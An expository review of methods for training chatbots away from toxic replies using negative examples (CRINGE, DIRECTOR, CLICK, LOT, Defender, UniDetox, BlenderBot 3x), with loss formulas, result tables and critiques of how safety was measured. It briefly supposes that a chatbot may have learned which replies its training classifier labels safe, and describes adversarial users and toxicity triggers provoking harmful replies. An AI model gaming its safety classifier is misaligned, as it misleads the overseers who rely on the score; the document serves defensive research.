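CRINGE, short for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration", needs no second head. For each token in a bad reply, Adolphs and colleagues take the model's five highest-scoring alternatives and draw one of them at random, favouring the likelier ones. If $s^-$ is the score of the bad token and $s^+$ that of the alternative, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \exp(s^- - s^+)\right)$$

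With scores of 3 for the bad token and 2 for the alternative, the loss is $\log(1 + e)$, about 1.31. If the bad token's score falls to 1 and the alternative's stays at 2, the loss drops to about 0.31. Each training step pushes the bad token's score down and the alternative's up by the same amount, and the push weakens as the alternative's score rises relative to the bad token's.

CRINGE was a response to a worry that unlikelihood training might promote rare or unsuitable words, since it doesn't control which tokens become more likely. CRINGE does control this, but it takes the alternative from the same chatbot it is correcting, so after a hateful message the replacement for "Yeah" could well be "Yes". Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the model being good enough to offer reasonable candidates.

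The method is called "iterative" because it repeats the training. After training on the labelled examples, the chatbot writes new replies to the contexts in the training data. A classifier labels those replies safe or unsafe, and the researchers add them to the data and train the chatbot again. The first round teaches the chatbot to avoid bad replies written by people and older bots. The second round uses the mistakes the chatbot still makes, which should make training more efficient. But every round uses the original contexts, so the chatbot gets no practice with unfamiliar ones.

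### Replies to toxic Wikipedia comments

Arora and colleagues designed the main toxicity test, and Adolphs and colleagues reused it. The labelled examples came from Wikipedia Toxic Comments, the adversarial conversations of the 2020 study and an earlier chatbot-safety collection. The chatbot, a BlenderBot trained on Reddit, then replied to toxic comments held out from the Wikipedia data, and a classifier counted the safe replies.

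One rival method was classifier reranking, in which the chatbot drafts several replies and a classifier picks the one it scores as safest. Another, PACER, combines a faster version of FUDGE's word-by-word steering with reranking at the end. To check that safer chatbots could still hold a conversation, Adolphs and colleagues also scored the word overlap between the chatbots' replies and human replies in friendly chat, from 0 to 100. The table gives their results, including a second count by Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments.

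| Method | Safe, trained classifier | Safe, Perspective API | Word overlap in friendly chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected chatbot | 59.4% | 77.2% | 15.9 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | not given | 15.4 |
| PACER | 73.1% | not given | 15.5 |
| Classifier reranking | 74.6% | not given | 15.3 |
| Unlikelihood training | 86.7% | 93.8% | 16.5 |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 100.0% | 16.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 16.5 |
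| CRINGE, iterated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 16.6 |

The methods that trained the chatbot on negative examples beat the ones that left it unchanged, without visibly harming ordinary conversation. The comparison is fair in that the same labelled data trained the chatbots and the reranking classifier. But it is not a fair test of unfamiliar toxic contexts, because the test comments came from the same Wikipedia collection as much of the training data, and a chatbot that has learned to handle thousands of such comments should handle a few more. *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, a public release of these comments, contains arguments between editors on discussion pages, which crowdworkers labelled as toxic or healthy.

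The near-perfect score for iterated CRINGE has another weakness, which is that the same classifier labelled the chatbot's replies in the training loop and scored its final replies. Iteration cut the share of replies that this classifier labelled unsafe from 5.5% to 0.1%, but we would expect such a drop if the chatbot had simply learned which replies the classifier labels safe.

Perspective gives some reassurance, since it took no part in the loop and also rated 99.9% of the replies safe. It isn't fully independent, however, because its own training data included Wikipedia comments. Its scores also showed smaller differences between methods. By those scores, DIRECTOR did as well as iterated CRINGE, even though DIRECTOR was never trained on a classifier's labels for its own replies. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the end of the service for December 31, 2026,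 after which nobody will be able to repeat the check.

DIRECTOR is the only one of the three methods that people judged on these comments. In a sample of 150, they rated 107 of its replies safe, against 54 for the unprotected chatbot, and preferred DIRECTOR's reply 67 times to 17, with 66 ties. DIRECTOR did improve safety, but by less than the classifier's ratings indicated. In Arora and colleagues' own runs, the classifier rated 60.7% of the unprotected chatbot's replies safe, compared with 90.3% and 93.3% for two versions of DIRECTOR, a four- to sixfold drop in unsafe replies. By human count, unsafe replies fell from 64% to 29%, a bit more than twofold. Human judges would probably have found more than one unsafe reply in a thousand from iterated CRINGE.

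The table also lacks a version of the chatbot trained only on the good replies. Without it, we can't tell how much of the rise from 59.4% came from the negative examples and how much from extra training on civil text.

### Why beating a reranker is not beating a filter

Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning New Skills after Deployment* that reranking only chooses among a chatbot's candidate replies and does not improve them, so at least one candidate must already be good. If the chatbot is very likely to answer an insult with another insult, all of its candidates may be variations on the same one.

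That seems to be what happened on the Wikipedia comments. Arora and colleagues describe their judge as an independent classifier, but according to their appendix, the reranker used the same model. The reranker should therefore have picked any draft that the judge would mark safe, so the 25% of replies that failed were almost certainly cases with no acceptable draft.

A two-stage system would have discarded those drafts and used a stock reply. If that classifier had been used both to filter and to score the replies, the system would have scored 100%, a result the 2020 team warned would be uninformative. The experiment can't show that training on negative examples beats a filter, because it didn't include a filter that could replace replies.

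Human judgments from two studies allow a rough comparison. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2020 study, people judged about 98% of a chatbot's replies to toxic Wikipedia comments safe with a filter, up from 68% without it. For DIRECTOR, the share rose from 36% to 71%. The chatbots differed a lot even without protection, and changing the subject is an easy way to be safe. Still, these results give no reason to think a filter would have done worse than DIRECTOR.

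### A harder test by another group

In *Click*, Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) supplied the missing comparison with training on good replies alone. They also tested the three methods and a fourth of their own on the adversarial conversations from 2020. Each system wrote 25 replies to every test conversation, and the score was the chance that at least one was toxic. The table also gives the share of word pairs in those replies that were distinct, since a chatbot can stay safe by always saying much the same thing.

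| Method | Chance of a toxic reply in 25 | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies only | 0.450 | 0.40 |
| Unlikelihood training | 0.453 | 0.42 |
| CRINGE | 0.437 | 0.42 |
| DIRECTOR | 0.164 | 0.26 |
| CLICK | 0.084 | 0.49 |

The negative examples added almost nothing for unlikelihood training and CRINGE. The measure is strict, since a chatbot with a 2.4% chance of a toxic reply on every attempt would score about 0.45. But the same measure was used for all the methods, and DIRECTOR did far better, though its replies were more repetitive.

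The way the chatbots chose their words may explain part of the difference from the Wikipedia results. Adolphs and colleagues used beam search, which looks for a single very likely reply, while Zheng and colleagues drew replies at random from the more likely options. CRINGE is designed to stop a bad token from ranking first. If the bad token scores 1 and the alternative scores 2, a search for the most likely word will pick the alternative, but a random draw between the two will still pick the bad one 27% of the time. Over 25 replies, that gives many chances for a toxic one. *Click* also describes only the token-by-token contrast in CRINGE, so the relabelling loop may have been missing.

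CLICK, the new method, compares whole replies. For a toxic reply $y^-$ and an acceptable one $y^+$ to the same message $x$, its loss is

$$\max\left(0,\; m + \log p(y^- \mid x) - \log p(y^+ \mid x)\right)$$

where $m$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the acceptable reply is likelier by that margin, which Zheng and colleagues set at 20, or a factor of nearly 500 million. Training can reach it by changing only the few words that make a reply toxic, without penalising every harmless word around them.

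Zheng and colleagues attribute part of the result to this freedom and to a rule for pairing replies of similar likelihood. It may matter more that CLICK's negative examples were replies the chatbot had written to the training prompts. Even with the worst version of the pairing rule, CLICK scored 0.200, less than half CRINGE's figure. Iterated CRINGE also learned from the chatbot's own replies, which may be why it did better than a single round.

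This result still deserves less weight because the same classifier labelled CLICK's training replies and judged the final ones, though human raters did find CLICK's replies less toxic than those of the other methods. The test conversations again came from the same source as the training data, so the test mainly measures which method learned the 2020 conversations best.

### The one split with new topics

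Only one of these experiments held out whole categories of examples, and it didn't concern toxicity. Xu, Ung and colleagues asked people what they would like help with from a chatbot that could search the internet, such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. Crowdworkers then tried these tasks with several chatbots and marked each reply as good or bad. The researchers kept 114 of the tasks out of the training data entirely.

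Adolphs and colleagues trained a larger chatbot, BlenderBot 2, on this feedback and again measured the word overlap between its replies and ones people had approved or written. The rows for good replies come from Xu, Ung and colleagues, who started from the same chatbot.

| Method | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2 | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| Classifier reranking | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| Good replies only | 15.5 | 17.0 |
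| Good replies and reranking | 16.0 | 18.0 |
| DIRECTOR | 16.7 | 17.1 |
| Unlikelihood training | 16.8 | 18.5 |
| CRINGE, one round | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, iterated | 18.0 | 17.8 |

The second round of CRINGE improved results on familiar topics but worsened them on new ones. Adolphs and colleagues suspected overfitting, where the chatbot adapts too closely to its training topics, though they said the question needed more analysis. Consistent with this, the extra round raised perplexity on human replies from 9.3 to 10.1 for familiar topics, but from 9.6 to 11.6 for new ones. The training loop may well be responsible, since it collects new replies only in old contexts and labels them with a classifier trained only on those contexts.

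A drop of 0.6 points in word overlap is small, and word overlap is a crude measure of answer quality. But the method with the best safety score on Wikipedia comments, 99.9%, was also the one that did worse when the topics changed, which is a reason not to treat that score as a sign of good generalisation.

On new topics, one round of CRINGE gained 3.1 points. Training on good replies alone gained 1.7, and adding a reranker raised that to 2.7. So with a separate classifier, the model achieved most of the gain from the best contrastive training, even though the classifier could only choose among drafts. DIRECTOR did slightly worse than good replies plus reranking, although a variant whose two heads shared nearly all their parameters reached 18.2.

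### From bad replies to worse replies

Preferences, where people mark which of two replies is better, soon replaced labels of "good" and "bad". In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested both approaches on a 7-billion-parameter model with the same human judgments. A language model compared the trained models' answers to general instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The model trained on demonstrations alone won 36.7% of the comparisons. CRINGE, which treated the preferred reply as good and the other as bad, won 47.7%, and DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, won 50.2%.

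A version of CRINGE adapted to pairs of replies did best, at 54.7%. It fades out the training signal once the preferred reply is much more likely than the other, which makes sense because the losing reply is often decent. These tests measured helpfulness. By then, plain CRINGE had also been used in a public chatbot, BlenderBot 3x.

Preference pairs include a better reply, but training on them doesn't guarantee that the probability lost by the worse reply goes to the better one. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that training a model to prefer refusals can shift probability from refusals to harmful replies.

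A more recent study of DPO, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), separated the part of the training signal that makes preferred replies more likely from the part that makes rejected ones less likely. It checked, at many points during training, how much each part raised the probability of the replies the finished model would give. On new prompts from the training dataset, nearly all of the increase came from the preferred replies. On less familiar prompts, taken from a different dataset, the preferred replies contributed more at first, but the rejected replies contributed more later in training.

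If that pattern holds generally, negative examples matter most for inputs the training data doesn't cover, much as their advocates claim. In support, Wang and colleagues found that gradually shifting the emphasis from preferred to rejected replies during training gave better results than ordinary DPO. But both datasets consisted of ordinary requests for help, with no abuse of the chatbot, and the two models they examined this way had under 3 billion parameters. We can therefore only guess whether the same thing happens with unfamiliar abuse.

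## Steering between a safe and a toxic model: the LOT experiment of 2023

Unlikelihood training, DIRECTOR and CRINGE learn from individual bad replies. In April 2023, Khalatbari and colleagues used a whole language model as the negative example. Their method, LOT ("Learn nOT to"), trains a chatbot to move away from a model tuned on toxic text and towards one tuned on safe text. The experiment was small, but the paper makes a direct claim about unseen toxic contexts, so it is worth checking how far the results support it.

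### Two helper models

LOT uses three language models: the chatbot that the developers want to make safer and two helpers. The researchers fine-tune one helper on safe text and the other on toxic text, then freeze both and update only the chatbot's weights.

At each position in a training reply, all three models receive the same text so far and compute a probability for every possible next word. Training then minimizes

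$$J = \xi\, L_{\text{MLE}} \;-\; \gamma\, \mathrm{JS}(p, p_{\text{toxic}}) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathrm{JS}(p, p_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $p$ is the chatbot's distribution over the next word, and $L_{\text{MLE}}$ is the ordinary imitation loss, which keeps the replies fluent and on topic. JS measures the distance between two distributions. Because of the minus sign, training increases the distance from the toxic helper (the push), while the last term reduces the distance from the safe one (the pull). The weights $\xi$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set how much each part counts.

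A toxic helper model provides more information than a toxic example. When unlikelihood training penalises "Yeah" after a bigoted remark, most of the lost probability can go to "Yes". A helper that has learned to agree with bigots should give both words a high probability, so steering away from it lowers both. Khalatbari and colleagues also count it as an advantage that the method needs no matched pairs of good and bad replies, since the quality of such pairs limits what a model can learn from them.

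Another benefit of using two helpers is that the push and the pull act mainly where toxic and safe text differ. Toxic replies consist mostly of harmless words, and unlikelihood training penalises all of them. In LOT, if both helpers give the same probabilities at some position and $\gamma = \lambda$, the push and the pull cancel exactly and only the imitation loss remains. The push alone would also move the model away from some of the ordinary English that the toxic model has learned.

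### Jensen–Shannon divergence

The distance in LOT's loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$, it starts from their average, $m = \frac{1}{2}(p+q)$, and measures how far each lies from it:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(a \,\|\, b) = \sum_x a(x) \log_2 \frac{a(x)}{b(x)}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is an older measure of how badly $b$ predicts words drawn from $a$. Swapping the two distributions changes KL but not JS.

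If a fair coin flip decides which of two models produces a word, the JS divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the word gives about the flip. It ranges from 0, when the models are identical, to 1, when they never use the same words. The maximum is 1 because the word then reveals which model was picked, and the result of a fair coin flip contains one bit of information.

Suppose the remark about the new colleague has only three possible replies, each a single word: a kind one, a neutral one and an insult.

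| | Kind | Neutral | Insult | Distance from toxic helper | Distance from safe helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic helper | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0 | |
| Safe helper | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | | 0 |
| Chatbot before training | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Chatbot after a shift | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

For the first distance, the average of the chatbot's and the toxic helper's distributions is (0.125, 0.225, 0.65). The KL divergence from that average is about 0.071 for the chatbot and about 0.086 for the toxic helper, so the JS is about 0.08. Before training, the chatbot is much closer to the toxic helper than to the safe one. Moving 0.3 of probability from the insult to the other two words reverses this. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both set to 1, the two distance terms together fall from 0.13 to −0.25, so training favours the shift.

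JS is flat where two distributions coincide, so a chatbot gets no push if it replies exactly like the toxic helper, and very little if it replies almost like it. The pull is strong in both cases because the safe helper is far away. In the example, the pull initially lowers the insult's score about one and a half times as strongly as the push does.

### Why the push needs a ceiling

Most training losses can't fall below zero, but a distance that training increases can grow without limit unless the measure has an upper bound.

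Suppose the toxic helper gives "teapot" a probability of one in a million after the remark about the colleague. A chatbot that always replied "teapot" would be about 20 bits from the toxic helper by KL divergence. A word ten times less likely would add another 3.3 bits, so training could keep gaining by choosing less and less likely words. By JS divergence, "teapot" is already close to the maximum of 1. The chatbot can therefore gain at most $\gamma$ per word from the push, while the imitation loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct word approaches zero.

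Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular text, shows the damage an unlimited loss term can do. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) examines the simplest approach, maximizing the usual training loss on the unwanted text. The model's usefulness quickly drops to zero, which the paper calls "catastrophic collapse". *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) uses JS instead and reports gentler training than with KL, partly because the gradient stays small when the model's prediction is far from its target.

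A ceiling on the distance doesn't protect the model completely. The word "teapot" would fully satisfy the push, and only the imitation loss and the pull rule it out. *f-FUM* (2026), which also maximizes JS for unlearning, cautions that a model can still drift when the distance is bounded, because drift also depends on the gradients, the learning rate and the number of updates.

In LOT, the choice between KL and JS divergence hardly mattered. The KL version scored 0.656 for toxicity and the JS version 0.610, while the KL version had slightly better perplexity. The researchers fine-tuned for only a few passes through the data, which may have been too short for problems with KL to appear.

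### The scores

Khalatbari and colleagues used consumer graphics cards to apply LOT to BlenderBot-small, a small public version of the chatbot from the earlier studies. They used 5,080 conversations for training and 191 for testing from BAD, the 2020 collection of adversarial conversations. They simplified the task so that the chatbot answered one message without the earlier conversation. A classifier from ParlAI, Facebook's toolkit for chatbot research, scored the replies for toxicity. Lower is better for both measures in the table.

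| Chatbot | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched BlenderBot-small | 3.130 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuned on all of BAD | 2.825 | 15.7 |
| Defender | 2.480 | 8.1 |
| LOT, push only | 1.270 | 7.7 |
| LOT, pull only | 1.229 | 7.0 |
| Fine-tuned on the clean part of BAD | 1.163 | 8.0 |
| LOT with KL | 0.656 | 7.1 |
| LOT | 0.610 | 7.3 |

LOT's score is about a fifth of the untouched chatbot's and about half that of clean-only fine-tuning. Its replies stayed fluent but contained fewer different words on average, 17 compared with the untouched chatbot's 23.

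These scores probably rest on very few flagged replies. If they are percentages of flagged replies, and each chatbot answered all 2,598 test messages, the classifier flagged about 16 replies from LOT and 30 from the clean-only chatbot. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. The JS and KL scores would differ by only one reply.

The untouched chatbot's score is also strikingly low. In the 2020 study, people judged 45% of the replies from a larger unprotected BlenderBot unsafe in adversarial conversations. The LOT test may have been easier, because the 2020 test conversations kept their earlier messages, and a provocation often looks harmless without them. But if the scores are percentages, the classifier probably also missed many unsafe replies. It may also share blind spots with the training data, because the team that collected BAD also produced ParlAI's safety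 classifiers.

The untouched chatbot may already have had some safety training. About 10% of its replies were canned sentences of the kind that developers substitute for toxic ones.

### How much did the toxic model contribute?

With only the push, LOT scored 1.270, slightly worse than the 1.163 from plain fine-tuning on clean messages. By the estimate above, the difference is about three replies, so the two are effectively tied. With only the pull, LOT scored 1.229, also no better than plain fine-tuning. It improved on plain fine-tuning only when it combined the push and the pull.

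That looks bad for the idea that a chatbot learns most from being shown what not to say, but a more favourable reading is possible, depending on which messages the imitation loss covered. Khalatbari and colleagues describe LOT as fine-tuned on BAD, in contrast to the baseline fine-tuned only on BAD's clean messages. About 39% of BAD's training messages are offensive. If the imitation loss covered those too, the push should be compared with ordinary fine-tuning on all of BAD, which scored 2.825. In that case, the push cut toxicity by more than half even though the chatbot was also learning to imitate offensive messages. The pull did about as well from the same starting point.

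On this reading, the push and the pull each achieve roughly the same result as deleting the offensive messages. Finding out what the toxic helper adds would require running the push, the pull and both together on the clean messages alone.

The clean-only result also fits poorly with the paper's argument. The researchers share the worry that clean-only models cope badly with toxic messages, yet in their own test such a model was LOT's strongest rival, with a toxicity score 63% below the untouched chatbot's. But "clean" may have applied only to the replies. If so, the model saw civil replies to toxic messages during training, which is closer to baked-in safety than to strict clean-only training.

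People also compared pairs of replies, one from LOT and one from another system. They chose LOT's reply as safer more than three times as often as that of the chatbot fine-tuned on all of BAD, and nearly twice as often as Defender's. They chose it as more fluent almost five times as often as the chatbot's and nearly six times as often as Defender's. For relevance to the conversation, LOT won 60% of comparisons with the chatbot and was about level with Defender. These figures show how often people preferred LOT, so they can't be read as rates of toxic replies.

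The human judges used a broader definition of toxicity than most classifiers do, because their instructions included biased remarks and harmful medical advice. Their verdict on LOT is therefore more valuable than the automatic score. However, they compared LOT with only two other systems, and neither was the chatbot fine-tuned only on clean data. The paper calls those two systems the best-performing baselines, but the clean-only chatbot had less than half the toxicity score of either.

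### Defender, the nearest thing to a filter

Khalatbari and colleagues included no blocklist or two-stage system. The closest method they included was Defender, which begins like a filter but tries to repair the reply instead of replacing it. Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues designed Defender to keep the conversation on topic (*Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, 2022).

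When a classifier flags the chatbot's draft, Defender finds the word in the draft that contributed most to the flag. It then looks for the word in the user's message that most influenced that word, hides it, and has the chatbot reply again. If a user writes "The new guy at work is an idiot" and the draft is "All foreigners are idiots", the suspect word in the draft is "idiots" and the likely trigger in the message is "idiot". The chatbot then replies to "The new guy at work is an ___". If the classifier flags the new reply, Defender hides another word.

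The design depends on finding a toxic word. "Yeah, they all are" contains none, and Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that Defender may fail in such cases.

In the original tests, which used a different chatbot, Defender and a two-stage system that changed the subject both removed every toxic reply, according to the classifier Toxic-bert. Hiding one word stopped most attacks, and hiding three stopped all of them. People rated 27 conversations for each method and found Defender's replies more relevant and fluent than the changes of subject. When the researchers attacked the chatbot themselves, they provoked toxic replies in only 10% of cases without Defender, and one round of Defender cut those replies by 70%.

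The perfect scores may again be inflated, because they came from Toxic-bert, the classifier that Defender also used to find toxic replies. In another experiment, the measured improvement depended heavily on the classifier. The team applied one round of Defender to GPT-2 on 100,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Toxic continuations fell by 81% according to Toxic-bert, but by 31% according to Perspective API and 23% according to the safety classifier from the 2020 study.

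In the LOT experiment, Defender's toxicity score was 21% below the untouched chatbot's, close to the 23% drop that the 2020 safety classifier had measured on GPT-2. Khalatbari and colleagues reimplemented Defender for single turns, and if they kept Toxic-bert as its detector, much of Defender's poor score may come from a mismatch between the detector and the judge. A filter built on a more sensitive classifier would probably have scored better. LOT's lead over Defender is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a good two-stage system, whose main fault in the earlier test was dull conversation.

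### Did LOT face any unfamiliar contexts?

The 191 test conversations came from the same collection as the training data, so this was another same-source test. The experiment didn't test any system on a new dataset, kind of harm or language, so it didn't measure the limited generalisation that the paper criticizes in earlier methods, or show that LOT generalises better.

The paper does give a reason to expect it. Drawing on Adolphs and colleagues' work on CRINGE, it argues that training on negative examples extracts more signal from a dataset of fixed size, which should improve generalisation. But more signal about the same contexts could also make a model fit those contexts more closely, as the second round of CRINGE seemed to do.

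LOT's design should help with new phrasings of familiar abuse, because the toxic helper covers toxic wordings that appear nowhere in the data. For an unfamiliar kind of harm, the helper may provide no guidance. A model tuned on insults doesn't necessarily give bad medical advice, so moving the chatbot away from it needn't improve the chatbot's medical advice. Both helpers also influence the chatbot only during training, and only on the contexts in the training data.

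An earlier method, DExperts, runs a safe model and a toxic model alongside the chatbot as it generates text. For each new word, it raises the scores of candidates that are more likely under the safe model than under the toxic one, and lowers the rest. It can therefore apply both models to a context that was absent from the chatbot's safety training, but it has to hold them in memory while the chatbot runs. LOT needs the extra memory only during training.

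Zheng and colleagues compared several methods on the BAD conversations. DExperts had a 30% chance of giving at least one toxic reply in 25, which was better than fine-tuning on good replies alone but much worse than DIRECTOR and CLICK. This is some independent support for steering between a safe and a toxic model, though the test data again came from the same source as the training data. Zheng and colleagues didn't test LOT, and nobody seems to have replicated it directly. Two later studies tested related methods on other datasets.

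### Pushing away without safe replies

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, fine-tuned four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions and answers, plus 1,000 harmful answers to toxic prompts, which made up about 0.5% of the data. The data included no safe replies to toxic prompts. Versions of the same models had generated the harmful answers after ordinary instruction training, and OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged them.

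Their loss measures distance by meaning. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. If $\hat{e}_w$ is the embedding of word $w$, scaled to length 1, and $b$ is the next word of the harmful answer, training increases

$$\Big\| \hat{e}_b - \sum_{w} p(w)\, \hat{e}_w \Big\|^2$$

Moving probability from "Yeah" to "Yes" gains little here, because the two embeddings should be close together. The distance also can't exceed 4, since neither vector is longer than 1.

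The team tested the models on 518 toxic prompts from four separate benchmarks, covering hateful speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions. As training went on, harmfulness scores from a classifier fell similarly for all four models, until the answers were nearly safe. A simpler penalty on the probability of the whole harmful answer also worked but needed more examples. KTO, a preference-training method given the same harmful answers as negative examples, did not produce a comparable improvement.

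Pushing a model away from harmful text can therefore work well without also pulling it toward safe text, even on prompts from datasets not used in training. In LOT's ablation, by contrast, the push alone only matched fine-tuning on clean text. The later models were far larger. They also learned from their own mistakes, which seemed to help in Zheng and colleagues' experiment too. Training on ordinary instructions presumably replaced part of the pull by keeping the answers sensible. The training and test data probably covered overlapping kinds of harm, though, so the test measured how well the models handled a new dataset more than a new kind of harm.

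### A toxic model tested on groups it hadn't targeted

The most relevant test comes from Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They then had the original and the toxic version generate text together, favouring words with a high value of

$$\log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{toxic}}(x)$$

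This yields text that the original model is much more likely to generate than the toxic one. The last step is to fine-tune a model on this text. The researchers show that, to a first approximation, this moves the model's weights in the opposite direction from training on hate speech. The method in effect turns negative examples into positive ones, which any other language model can learn to imitate.

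They took the test prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of subtly hateful statements. Some prompts concerned groups that the toxic model's training examples had targeted, while others concerned people with physical or mental disabilities, whom those examples had not targeted. The table shows the chance that a classifier rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic. The researchers used DExperts with only a toxic helper. The row for ordinary GPT-2 text is a control in which the models trained on text from GPT-2 XL without any contrast with the toxic version.

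| Model and method | Familiar groups | New groups |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B, untouched | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary GPT-2 text | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| DExperts | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| UniDetox | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA2-7B, untouched | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary GPT-2 text | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| DExperts | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| UniDetox | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The improvement carried over almost fully to the new groups. On LLaMA2, UniDetox cut the rate by 50% for familiar groups and 47% for new ones. Judging by the control, the contrast with the toxic model produced nearly all of the gain on LLaMA2, whereas ordinary text achieved about half of the gain on Falcon. Keeping the toxic helper at run time, as DExperts does, gave no consistent advantage on new groups. DExperts did slightly better than UniDetox on Falcon and clearly worse on LLaMA2.

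This is evidence that learning from a toxic model can also work for groups that its training examples did not target, which the LOT experiment never tested. The evidence is limited, though. Hateful remarks about disabled people have a lot in common with other hateful remarks, and the models only continued sentences. They were not tested in conversation or compared with a filter. The researchers also chose their settings by the average result on a validation set that covered all the groups, including the new ones.

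The figures in the table come from the stronger of two learning rates. With the weaker one, LLaMA2's rate for new groups fell only from 0.49 to 0.45. The stronger one made the text noticeably more repetitive and lowered LLaMA2's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 41.7% to 36.3%.

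## BlenderBot 3x: negative examples tested on conversations with real users

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) tested a chatbot on messages from the public, which none of the experiments described so far did. They used CRINGE to train the chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, on conversations that ordinary people had held with its predecessor, BlenderBot 3. Both chatbots are now outdated. BlenderBot 3 went online in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and the main safety tests used a version with only 3 billion parameters. But the study shows how well training data from paid workers prepared a chatbot for real users, and what happened when researchers penalised unsafe replies without offering a replacement.

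### Who talked to BlenderBot 3

The full chatbot had 175 billion parameters, could search the internet and kept a long-term memory, according to *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Meta opened it to adults in the United States as a two-stage system, with a classifier filter and stock replies. Within days, Fortune (2022) reported that the chatbot had displayed antisemitic stereotypes and repeated election denial claims.

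Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if the filter's classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and estimated that about 30% of users held such conversations. In the data, this rule picks out 26% of conversations, which contain 29% of users' messages. They admit that the cut-off is fairly arbitrary. A 1% cut-off would pick out 47% of conversations, since a single flagged message would then usually be enough.

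Crowdworkers' ratings suggest that the split is still meaningful. They judged 23.0% of users' messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 4.8% in the others. For the chatbot's replies, the figures were 2.4% and 0.6%. The chatbot was therefore inappropriate far less often than the adversarial users, but about four times as often with them as with other users.

The mix of users also changed over time. Users recruited through a small advertising campaign before the launch were much less hostile, and much less interested in divisive politics or in Meta itself, than those who came later. Xu and colleagues connect the change to news coverage and social media posts. A safeguard that passes a trial with early users may therefore be used with a rather different public a few weeks later.

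### Training data from elsewhere brought no gain

Users could give each reply a thumbs up or down, but their ratings were unreliable. Crowdworkers judged 46% of the replies that users had marked inappropriate to be good. The team therefore trained a classifier, called a reward model, to predict whether people would rate a reply good or bad. It was right 80.7% of the time when trained on 94,428 ratings from users, and 88.8% of the time when trained on 22,928 ratings from crowdworkers instead. The team trained the final version on both sets of ratings and existing safety datasets.

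The team then tried several additions to the training data of the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3. The table gives the share of replies to users' messages that the reward model rated good, and their word overlap with replies that lab members had approved or written. From the third row down, the training data is the public datasets plus replies from the deployment.

| Added training data | Good replies | Word overlap |
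|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Public datasets with negative examples | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| All of the chatbot's replies, as good examples | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Replies that users rated good or bad | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Replies that the reward model labelled good | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Replies that the reward model labelled good or bad | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, with a second round of CRINGE | 94.5% | 17.76 |

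Contrastive training on the public datasets didn't improve the replies. Xu and colleagues suspect that the data was too far from what real users say. That fits the results, but the datasets also covered specific skills: feedback on internet searches, preferences for helpful answers, comments on photographs in various styles, and contradictions. None focused on abuse, and the test measured the quality of replies, so the result is only indirect evidence about unfamiliar toxic contexts.

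Data from the deployment helped a lot, but it isn't clear how much the negative examples contributed. Adding them to the good examples raised the share of the chatbot's replies that the reward model rated as good by only 0.1 percentage points. Word overlap rose by 0.84 points. Word overlap is the more trustworthy measure here, because the reward model was also used to choose the good and bad examples that the chatbot trained on.

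### The old filter on new users

The same change of setting seems to have hurt the filter even more. Its classifier had been trained on BAD, the 2020 collection of adversarial conversations, and on three older collections. It scored an F1 of 51.4 out of 100 for detecting unsafe messages from the deployment, and 98.4 after retraining with labelled deployment data.

The first figure understates how good the old classifier was, because the same classifier had been running as the filter. Suppose the chatbot drafts 1,000 unsafe replies and the filter catches 900. Stock replies replace those 900, so the only unsafe replies on record are the 100 it missed. If researchers later run the classifier over the record, it will miss those 100 again and appear to catch nothing, although it caught 90% of the unsafe drafts. The measured score was well above zero presumably because the test also included messages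 from users, which stay on record even if the filter flags them.

There was probably still a real loss. Lin and colleagues tested classifiers on a random sample of users' queries to another chatbot, rather than on one filter's failures. A classifier trained on a mix of six other datasets scored 42.7, while the same kind of classifier trained on queries to that chatbot scored 72.1. The gap was 29 points, compared with 47 for BlenderBot 3.

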